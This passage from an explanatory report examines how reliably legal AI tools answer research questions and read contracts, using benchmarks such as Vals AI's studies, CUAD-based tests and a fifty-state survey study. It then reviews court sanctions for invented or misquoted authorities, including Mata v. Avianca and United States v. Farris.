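The next substantial comparison was the *VLAIR* report on legal research from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms including Paul Hastings and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals put the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymised answers.

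Each answer received a weighted score. Accuracy counted for 50%, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) for 40%, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear and ready to share) for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, with Counsel Stack highest, and the lawyers scored 69%. LawSites gives the accuracy scores:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
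| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist legal tools but scored 70% on authoritativeness, while they averaged 76%. Access to a legal database apparently improved the tools' citations more than the accuracy of their answers.

An accuracy score of 80% could mean that anywhere from 20% to 60% of the answers were flawed. The graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion despite a minor legal or factual error could still get two. An average of 80% is 2.4 points out of three, which would result if 20% of the answers lost all three points or if 60% lost one point each. The score therefore cannot be compared with Stanford's hallucination rates.

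The citation scores have a similar problem. An answer that cited amended or superseded law could get two out of three points for authoritativeness. A score of one could mean that the citations did not support the answer or that a citation was missing, so the published results do not show how often a product misgrounded a statement.

The lawyers' lower score may partly reflect the grading, which compared each answer with a model answer and favoured thoroughness. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofits, the lawyers gave a short answer without the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. But when a question about California law mentioned a "sponsor" and a "broker", the lawyers recognised that it was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if it were about real estate.

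The largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the Vals benchmark. vLex withdrew its product Vincent before publication, telling LawSites that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals let any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores may be better than those of the full group. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer. An earlier Vals study, from February 2025, included CoCounsel, Vincent and Harvey, but it tested them on documents rather than legal research.

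### What has anyone tested in 2026?

No independent 2026 test of CoCounsel Legal, Vincent or Harvey on general legal research appears to be public. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested a feature of Lexis Protégé and a related Westlaw tool on fifty-state surveys, in which a lawyer asks which states have a particular rule. Both companies advertise that AI can produce these surveys in minutes.

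A Stanford study used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile over about six months. Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis's 64%. Judging from the other published figures, the correct answer was "yes" for about 42% of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have done about as well as Westlaw's.

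Westlaw's tool named too many states, and Lexis's named too few. Westlaw's found 91% of the states that had a given rule, but only half of the states it named were correct. Lexis's found only 29% of the states it should have, though 69% of those it named were correct. One question asked which states let workers with too few recent wages qualify using wages from a different period. The Department of Labor listed 38 states. Westlaw's tool named 49, including 37 of the 38, while Lexis's named 19, including 15 of the 38.

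In many of its false positives, Westlaw cited sources that did not support its claim. For example, when asked which states can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it wrongly included Alaska, citing provisions on food stamp recovery and child support that do not authorize such deductions. Lexis's errors were mostly omissions.

Lexis's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. They asked 24 of the questions in two ways, once about all the states together and once about three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller groups. A lawyer could quickly check an answer by asking again about the states that matter most.

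These scores have several weaknesses. The government's tables were incomplete. Afane and colleagues found that 135 of the 181 apparent false positives from their own research system, STARA, were real laws that the tables had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, though doing so would probably help Westlaw little, since only 5 of the 47 apparent false positives they checked were right. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the context from their questions. The study covers one area of law and one specialised feature, so it is weak evidence of how well either company's main assistant answers an ordinary question.

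Researchers still rely on the 2024 measurements because there are no newer ones. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* cited the 17% to 33% range for commercial tools. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that they measure different tasks.

Thomson Reuters reports in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) that its CoCounsel Legal completed 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes each, compared with an estimated six hours for a lawyer. Experienced attorneys preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. That is impressive if the reference answers were good, but the company wrote the test and chose what to report.

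Alexander, a vice president at the company, also writes that misattribution can be more dangerous than fabrication. The company's benchmark counts several kinds of misattribution separately, but Alexander's article gives no rates for them, although these would be the figures most comparable with Stanford's.

### Does the authority license the answer?

The Stanford graders used their own legal judgement to decide whether a citation was good enough. Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to test whether the authority warrants the claim, and to record the jurisdiction, date and procedural stage to which their judgement applies.

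Their appeal-deadline example shows why a checker needs to know the facts of the user's case. Suppose two people lose federal civil cases on 1 May 2026, one against a private company and the other against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Both ask an assistant whether they have 30 days to appeal, and it tells both "yes", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The answer is right for the first person, whose deadline is 1 June because 31 May is a Sunday. It is wrong for the second, who has until 30 June because the limit in agency cases is 60 days. A checker that sees only the answer, the citation and the source must give both answers the same mark, because they are identical.

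The procedural stage can also change the result. If the person who lost to the company filed a timely motion asking the trial court to reconsider its judgment, the 30 days may not start until the court rules on that motion. Taranukhin and Shwartz's model answer for the private case therefore includes advice to check for such motions.

An ordinary faithfulness check could catch the error in this example if the checker had the user's question as well as the rule. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) expressly makes its 30-day limit subject to the exception in 4(a)(1)(B), so the checker could see that the answer had left out a condition in its own source. An overruled case such as *Casey* is a better example of an error this check can miss, because nothing in the opinion itself could show that it was later overruled.

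Human experts would probably catch both errors without the proposal. Under the Stanford labels, "you have 30 days" is incorrect in the agency case and counts as a hallucination. The proposal adds more to automatic scoring, which may check only that a citation exists and is on topic. It also separates errors that a single hallucination rate combines but a developer would fix differently, such as using another state's law, relying on a repealed rule or presenting a dissent as binding.

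Taranukhin and Shwartz also score whether the system should have answered, refused or asked for more information. In the agency case, "I cannot provide legal advice" fails even though it contains nothing false, because the system could have given the 60-day rule. If a tenant asks how long they have to sue over broken heating but doesn't say where the flat is, the system should ask for the location before giving a deadline.

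Errors with worse consequences count for more. If *w* is the weight of a claim, the weighted error rate is

sum of *w* over the unsupported claims / sum of *w* over all the claims.

Suppose an answer contains four correct background statements, each weighted 1, and one wrong deadline, weighted 5. Its unweighted error rate is 20%, but its weighted error rate is 5/9, or about 56%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to set them in advance and report how much the results depend on them.

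One objection to this scheme is its cost, but Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, which seems affordable for a vendor or a large law firm. Disagreement between graders is more worrying. The Stanford graders disagreed on 7 of 48 answers with only three final labels, and this scheme has seven labels for support alone. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that evaluators should label unsettled law as unsettled and publish their agreement on each dimension separately. Those steps would show where the labels are unreliable without making them reliable.

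The evidence so far comes from a small pilot, for which Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all six questions and 18 answers themselves. The pilot shows that an answer can cite a real, relevant source and still fail their test, but it doesn't measure how often commercial tools give such answers. They accept that their case would be weaker if the new scores rarely led to different conclusions from existing measures, and they propose to check this by putting 20 to 50 questions to several public systems.

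## How faithfully do assistants read contracts and case files?

When a lawyer asks about an uploaded contract or case file, the answer should be somewhere in the documents, so the assistant doesn't have to find the right law. But contracts often spread the answer to one question over several clauses, or over several documents the parties signed years apart. Lawyers use these assistants to answer questions, pull terms into a table, summarise, compare versions, mark up drafts (redlining) and build chronologies of events.

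### A worked example

Suppose a company pays a supplier to host its data. The invented agreement includes these clauses:

> 1.1 "Charges" means the fees that the Customer paid for hosting in the twelve months before the claim arose.
>
> 9.1 The Supplier's liability for a claim shall not exceed 100% of the Charges.
>
> 9.2 Clause 9.1 does not apply to a breach of clause 14 (Confidentiality).

The parties later signed an amendment:

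> 3. In clause 9.1, "150%" replaces "100%" for claims arising on or after 1 April 2026.

In the twelve months before June 2026, the customer paid the supplier £200,000 for hosting and £100,000 for staff training. The customer's lawyer uploads the agreement, the amendment and the payment records, and asks what cap applies to a claim arising that June.

A correct answer is "The cap is £300,000, which is 150% of the hosting fees, but there is no cap for a breach of confidentiality." Here are three unfaithful ones.

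*"The cap is £200,000, except for breaches of confidentiality."* This answer leaves out the amendment because the signed copy was a scan and the software extracted no usable text when converting it. A lawyer who follows the citation to clause 9.1 will find "100% of the Charges" and may think this confirms the answer.

*"The cap is £450,000, except for breaches of confidentiality."* The £450,000 includes training fees because the model gave "Charges" its everyday meaning. The search had returned clause 9 and the amendment but missed the definition of "Charges" in clause 1.1, which mentions neither liability nor a cap.

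The model's answer, "The cap is £300,000 for all claims," left out the exception in clause 9.2. The model had received every relevant passage and got the arithmetic right, so the error occurred when it wrote the answer.

Only the last of these answers conflicts with the passages the model received. A checker using the same passages would probably accept the other two.

### When the definition is somewhere else

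Searches of a contract often miss the definitions needed to answer a question about it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used a model to write multiple-choice questions about real commercial contracts. Each answer depended on a defined term, but their searches returned the definition only 29% to 44% of the time. One distribution agreement defined "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 gave the wrong answer when asked whether the distributor had to report use of a similar name that was not on the list. It answered correctly once it had the definition.

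Supplying the definition cut GPT-5.6's error rate on 1,500 questions from 21.3% to 16.0%, correcting 163 answers but spoiling 83 that had been right. Some definitions point to another document, and one question depended on an exhibit redacted from the contract. Some of the remaining errors are probably faults in the test. A model wrote the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the sources, both supported the key on only 13.

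Asking the same question again is a poor way to catch these errors. In a separate test with invented business vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was asked ten more times each question it had got wrong, and for 41% of them it gave the same wrong answer every time. When a document gave a familiar word a new meaning, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

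Models can also answer correctly without reading the relevant clause, because they are good at guessing hidden terms. In a further test by Arbel and Hoffman, using 119 recent commercial contracts, six models identified the hidden clause from four options 87% of the time, and 93.6% of the time when it matched the usual default. A system that was largely guessing could therefore score well on a test made up mostly of standard clauses. All six models also failed on the same five contracts, which suggests that a second model will not reliably catch the first one's mistakes.

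### The Vals study of February 2025

Vals AI published the first independent test of commercial products on this kind of work in February 2025. Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips and other law firms supplied more than 500 samples covering seven tasks. The vendors that took part were Harvey, Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel), vLex (Vincent AI) and Vecflow (Oliver).

According to LawNext, a group of lawyers did the same work, which they received as ordinary client requests without knowing they were part of a study. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* reports that Vals then used software to compare each anonymized response with a model answer. The table combines LawNext's figures with the product results in Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) and *CoCounsel* (2025).

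| Task | Best tool | Its score | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Harvey | 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Chronology | Harvey | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Transcript analysis | Harvey | 77.8% | 53.7% |
| Summaries | CoCounsel | 77.2% | 50.3% |
| Data extraction | Harvey | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Redlining | Harvey | 65.0% | 79.7% |
| Research in US company filings | Oliver | 55.2% | 70.1% |

The lawyers did better on redlining and on research in company filings, which Oliver was the only tool to attempt. They tied with Harvey on chronologies. Harvey's lead on data extraction may be due to chance, since both scores have a margin of error of about three points. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the tools beat the lawyers on easy cases but fell short on complex ones that needed more reasoning.

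Results varied a good deal between products. Vincent AI scored 72.7% on document questions, barely above the lawyers, and 53.6% on redlining, according to Vals AI's *Vincent AI* (2025).

These scores, like those in Vals's later study of legal research, are not error rates, because a response can lose marks for leaving out an expected point or declining to answer as well as for misstating the document. Vincent AI sometimes refused to answer when it lacked enough data, and LawNext reports that this lowered its scores, even though a refusal doesn't misrepresent the document. But a response may lose few marks for an invented detail if the marking criteria don't cover it.

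The lawyers scored only 50.3% on summaries, probably because they wrote short ones, much as a brief answer lost them marks in the later study. The percentage doesn't show whether a client would have needed the points they left out.

The set of products is also incomplete. Vendors chose their tasks and could withdraw from any of them before publication, according to The Akron Legal News. LexisNexis withdrew from all seven tasks and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date. The other products have had nearly two years to change too, so the study is now mainly useful for showing which tasks were hard.

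### Missed clauses and invented ones

More recent tests often reuse *CUAD* (2021), an older collection of 510 contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses. A typical test gives a model a contract and a question for each of 41 types of clause, such as "What is the renewal term?" The model must return the relevant passage or report that there isn't one. ContractNLI, another older collection, pairs a contract with a statement such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." According to *CEBench* (2024), the model must decide whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and identify the evidence.

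The most dangerous kind of omission is a false report that a clause is absent, because it comes with no citation to check. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 102 CUAD contracts. GPT-4.1 wrongly reported "no related clause" for 7.1% of the clauses that existed, Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1.1%. Gemini had the lowest rate of the three, but its overall score for finding the right passages was well below GPT-4.1's.

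*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in newer models on all 510 contracts, giving each model the full text each time.

| Model | Existing clauses missed | Absent clauses reported as present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The models that missed fewer clauses invented more of them. In CUAD's test set, about 30% of the questions have a matching clause. At that rate, a lawyer who asked GPT-5.2 all 41 questions about one contract would get one or two missed clauses and three or four invented ones. The invented ones are easier to catch, because the lawyer can look for the passage and see that it isn't there or concerns something else.

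Yadav and Gurugubelli also report that the models got the content wrong in about half of the clauses they correctly detected (51.8% for GPT-5.2). That number almost certainly overstates the problem. An LLM judge compared each extraction with the passage that CUAD's annotators had marked, and failed it if either contained a condition that the other lacked. The judge did not have the contract, so it could fail a model for "adding" a condition when the model had accurately included an exception from the next paragraph. Nobody checked the judge's labels against human ones.

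Comparing types of clause is somewhat more useful, because the same judge marked them all. GPT-5.2 failed on 29.7% of clauses about dates and periods, 64.8% of those about obligations and entitlements, and 70.3% of those about amounts. Obligations often come with conditions and exceptions, so there is more to get wrong, as in the worked example, where the exception is the easiest part of the cap to leave out. For amounts, Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models fall back on figures common in other contracts.

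An assistant may also report that a contract denies something when the contract has no clause on it. This was the most common mistake when *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) asked three models whether each of ten contracts covered, denied or did not address 58 scenarios. A client who relies on such an answer might give up a claim that the contract leaves open.

LegalOn, which sells contract review software, lists similar problems in *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026). General-purpose models would find a review period without checking that it lasted at least 30 days, or approve a clause that met only one of two requirements. They were also unreliable at confirming that a required statement was missing. These failures are plausible, but the benchmark's ranking, which puts LegalOn first, is weak evidence. LegalOn's product checked each requirement separately, while its competitors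 had to check all of them in one pass. A lawyer using a general chatbot can also ask one question at a time, which would probably close some of the gap.

### Long files and sets of documents

Lawyers rarely work on just one short contract. Deposition transcripts can easily exceed a hundred pages (Hron, 2025, *Legal AI Benchmarking*), and some tasks require several documents at once. The Vals study gave an early sign of how much harder this is. CoCounsel scored 73.2% on data extraction overall but only 61.7%, still the best of any tool, on a task that involved 40 fields across three credit agreements.

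Buying a company involves many more documents. The buyer's lawyers receive a "data room" of contracts, accounts and filings and must report the risks. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe LEXI, a system they are building with a German law firm for this work. LEXI first assigns each document to one of 72 types, and the type determines which questions the model must answer about it. If LEXI filed a shareholder agreement as a loan, the model would answer the wrong questions, and the report could omit important terms without stating anything false. In a test on two real data rooms totalling 149 documents, the first choice of type by GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on was right for 98.1% of documents in one and 95.2% in the other. Lawyers can correct the wrong types before the system starts extracting information.

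For each question, LEXI returns an answer with supporting quotations and labels the answer as copied from the document, inferred or not found. Software then searches the document for each quotation and highlights the ones it finds. This check catches invented quotations but not misgrounding, so "100% of the Charges" in the worked example would pass.

A human expert compared 41 of LEXI's extracted answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched. That is encouraging, but a system with a 7% error rate would still get all 41 right about one time in twenty. The expert didn't assess the quotations. LEXI also doesn't yet match amendments to the contracts they change, a planned feature that the £200,000 answer shows is essential.

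A chronology is harder to check than a table of terms, because its entries come from many documents and depend on one another. If a letter is dated only "Tuesday" and the assistant picks the wrong week, a warning sent before the accident can appear to come after it. The assistant must also distinguish what happened from what a witness alleged. The Vals score of 80.2% doesn't separate wrong dates from missing events, though a lawyer would treat them very differently.

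In the newest tests, models must produce a finished piece of work. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives a model a set of files and tools to search and edit them, then grades the result against a long list of criteria. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, count a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reports that in May 2026 leading models passed fewer than 10% of the tasks by that standard.

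Yet *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Thomson Reuters, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 86.9% on the same benchmark, presumably by counting the share of criteria that the model met. The benchmark has about 75,000 criteria for some 1,200 tasks, or roughly 60 per task. A model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 60 in only about 9% of tasks (0.96⁶⁰). Both ways of scoring are reasonable. The share of criteria met gives a better idea of how much of the work is usable, while the stricter standard of meeting every criterion shows how rarely a lawyer could send the work out unchanged. Neither measures how often a model makes unsupported statements, because the criteria also cover legal judgement.

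### Comparing and marking up drafts

Ordinary comparison software lists every word that differs between two versions of a contract, so a lawyer doesn't need a language model to find the changes. An assistant is more useful for explaining what the changes do, and the lawyer can check its explanation against the list to see whether it missed any changes.

Redlining is harder to score, since there is rarely one right edit. The companies micro1 and Crosby built a 2026 benchmark from three simulated negotiations between a small software company and larger customers. Lawyers marked up the contracts over four turns and wrote criteria based on the changes they considered most important. A panel of three language models judged that GPT-5.5 met 50.5% of the criteria, Claude Fable 5 47.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 45.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 44.4%. The published results don't include a second lawyer's score on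 the same criteria. Because lawyers disagree about negotiation, a good one might fall well short of 100%.

All four models did worst on the opening markup, where they met only 18% to 30% of the criteria. This was also the stage at which the lawyers agreed most about what mattered. Later, the models tended to accept whatever the other side proposed. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting a change, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. An assistant's approval of the other side's draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is acceptable.

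These are mostly failures of judgement, but the models' longer edits also make unfaithful changes harder to spot. The lawyers' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averaged between 318 and 518. If a model replaces a whole paragraph to change one percentage, the reviewer has to reread the paragraph to check that no exception has disappeared.

AI looks more promising for routine drafting. Ambrogi (2025), in *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study*, compares AI tools with lawyers and concludes that AI may be best suited to routine, low-risk contracts, while complex negotiations still need people.

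Before a contract is signed, someone also has to check the final text for mistakes such as a misused defined term or a reference to the wrong clause. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing such errors for *ContractScrub*, and only one of the leading models tested found more than 60% of them, averaged across the types of error. If an assistant reports no such errors, that is therefore weak evidence that the contract has none.

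Mistakes in reading contracts are probably less visible to the public than mistakes in court papers. In *United States v. Farris*, where the lawyer's staff had uploaded court papers, judges caught the false quotations. Advice on a contract is usually confidential, and it may go unchecked unless the parties have a dispute. A customer who settled for £200,000 because of a wrong answer about the cap might never discover that the cap was £300,000.

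## What have courts done about invented and misquoted authorities?

The first widely known case of AI-invented authorities in court papers was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

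In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel found bad faith, largely because of what the lawyers did after the challenge. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote Castel's line that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

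US courts have dealt with most AI errors under rules like Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates ChatGPT by decades. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that "existing law" or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims.

### How many decisions there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because there was little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

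Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already listed for 2026. The United States dominates the list partly because its court records are easier to get.

Charlotin records whether the material was invented, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and one decision can involve all three. Among the 50 newest entries in an early May 2026 version of the database, 42 involved invented material, 15 misrepresented material and 12 false quotations. Misrepresentation is more common in the database as a whole than in those 50 entries. *Commit or Abstain?* found that in 933 of 2,203 decisions (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

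These numbers are not an error rate. The database includes a decision only if a court discussed the use of AI and, with some exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The count therefore depends on three unknown quantities:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with such an error × share of those errors that a court notices and writes about.

If courts addressed one in every ten errors in a written decision, a thousand decisions could come from a million AI-assisted filings with a 1% error rate or from 100,000 with a 10% error rate. The count can also rise because judges check more carefully or Charlotin gets better at finding decisions.

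*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count of about 955 US decisions with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, or about one decision per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the count includes only the errors that someone caught. Many of the 40 million cases also probably never included an AI-assisted brief, which further weakens the comparison.

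The number of new decisions seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of the fall is due to delays in recording decisions. Charlotin added 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of them date from before October, since the fourth quarter has only 117. Late additions will narrow the gap between the first and third quarters, but they may not close it.

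Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Some laboratory evidence conflicts with his explanation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared successive ChatGPT models and found that the share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% for early models to 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so newer models could still explain a decline in 2026.

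### *United States v. Farris*

The clearest case involving a legal product that worked from uploaded documents is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky and appealed after the trial judge applied a sentencing increase for a leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed an opening brief and a reply.

The appeal judges first became suspicious because the opening brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. One was supposedly from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the others from two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges found no similar wording in other relevant authorities, so Howe did not seem to have only mixed up the citations.

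The briefs also misstated the court's decisions in both cases. The opening brief said that the court in *Washington* had reversed a role increase on similar facts, when it had upheld one. It also said that the court in *Anthony* had set aside an increase because nothing showed that the defendant directed anyone. In fact, the defendant had conceded being a director and supervisor, and the court set aside the increase because of a counting question unrelated to Farris's appeal.

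The court ordered Howe to explain and to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority. Howe replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court papers to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. The reply brief was produced in the same way. Howe's office had acquired the product in August 2025, and he had not used it this way for an appeal before. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

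The uploaded papers covered what had happened in Farris's case, but CoCounsel had to get the law from somewhere else. The opinion does not explain whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and *Anthony* and misreported them, or wrote about them from its training. Every authority the judges questioned was real, so checking that the cited authorities existed would not have caught the errors. Searching the sources for the quoted words would have shown that all three quotations were inaccurate, but someone would have had to read *Washington* to learn that the court had upheld the increase.

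The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. They warned that AI can contribute to errors "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford and Yale study of those tools. They denied Howe payment for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent the opinion to the court's chief judge for possible discipline and to the Kentucky bar. Farris got a new lawyer and new briefs but had to wait longer for a ruling on the sentence.

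Other decisions involve legal AI products. Charlotin lists two from late April 2026: a $1,001 fine in California over one invented case and one misrepresented case, where the tool was CoCounsel, and a $2,500 sanction over three invented cases, where the tool was Lexis+ Protégé. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

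These entries can't show which products are safest. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". When an entry names a tool, the name may come from the lawyer, who has a reason to blame a respected product.

Lawyers who blame a respected source sometimes avoid sanctions. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January 2026 decision listed in Charlotin, a California federal judge refused to sanction a lawyer for citing a non-existent case. The judge found that the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law and had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

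### What penalties courts impose

Most consequences are mild. Of the 50 entries from spring 2026, 19 include a warning and ten list a sum of money. Sixteen of the warnings went to people representing themselves, while all nine US entries that list a sum involved lawyers. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000.

The table gives one example of each main consequence.

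| Consequence | Case | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Butler v. Fidelity*, New York, 2026 | Warned a self-represented litigant over invented, misquoted and misrepresented cases |
| Lost argument | *Nisland v. Gericke*, Iowa, 2026 | Treated issues as waived because the litigant gave no valid authority |
| Lost case | *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, Maine, 2023 | Dismissed the complaint and awarded fees and costs |
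| Fine | *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit, 2026 | Imposed $30,000 on two lawyers |
| Penalties and fees | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Ordered payments of about $110,200 |
| Removal | *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit, 2026 | Replaced the lawyer and ordered new briefs |
| Public censure | *Matter of Matos*, New York, 2025 | Censured a lawyer over three misrepresented cases |
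| Suspension | Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026 | Suspended a lawyer indefinitely |

*Couvrette* has the largest US total that Vaquill found for a case involving a lawyer. After the invented cases came to light, someone deleted them from the filing but left in the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar attempt in Delaware, where a lawyer removed the quotation marks from false quotations but kept the false propositions. Both changes made the filings harder to check, because readers could no longer look up the deleted cases or search for the quoted words.

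Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Ohio suspension rested on five client matters, one of which involved AI. Another was a roofing dispute that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against the lawyer. In the AI matter, the lawyer had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. A federal judge asked for copies and received 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, the lawyer offered three different cases before admitting that the four could not be found. The judge, who also found that the brief misrepresented seven other cases, imposed a $7,500 penalty. The lawyer had paid none of it by the disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

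The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* is a better guide to the penalties for AI errors alone. Vaquill reports that in June 2026 the court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that a lesser sanction might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct the brief. The Fifth Circuit made a similar comment when it imposed a $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher v. Experian*. In Colorado, a lawyer served a 90-day suspension after discovering the invented cases before a hearing, keeping quiet and then blaming an intern.

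Getting most citations right is not much of a defence. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes New York's *LeTennier* appeal, in which the papers contained 23 fake citations and counsel told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the AI errors, noting that counsel had cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem.

Courts also act when every cited case is real. Besides the censure in *Matos*, Charlotin lists a Vermont case with a single false quotation. The lawyer had to file the court's order in all of his or her pending state cases, which could damage a lawyer's reputation more than a small fine would.

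Courts sometimes reverse penalties on review. In *Mavy*, an Arizona social security case, a magistrate judge imposed several sanctions on a lawyer for failing to check citations. The court later reversed all of them, then reinstated two on other grounds: striking out the brief and withdrawing the lawyer's permission to appear.

### Who gets the blame

Courts have held lawyers and firms responsible for other people's work on a brief. In *Farris*, a staff member ran the software, but the judges held that Howe or another attorney was responsible for supervising the work. In *Mata*, the firm shared responsibility for the $5,000 penalty with the two lawyers who made the error.

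Lawyers who appear outside their home state usually need the court's permission, and often a local lawyer who joins them on the case. A federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned four lawyers in such a case, according to a news report that Currier (2026) reproduces. The judge barred two of them from the district for two years and fined them $3,500 and $2,500. The other two, who were local counsel, were fined $1,000 each. The smaller fines suggest that local counsel were less to blame, but that joining a case in that role still carries some duty to check it.

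Courts have also started to criticise opposing lawyers for failing to catch invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations, and found the appeal frivolous. Yet it refused to award the opposing lawyers their fees, because they had not alerted the court to the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from the court's own order. The ABA Journal reports that judges have since criticised such lawyers more strongly. Opposing lawyers are well placed to check citations, since they usually know the relevant cases and have a reason to look for mistakes, but expecting them to do so makes their clients pay for checking someone else's work.

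### England and Wales

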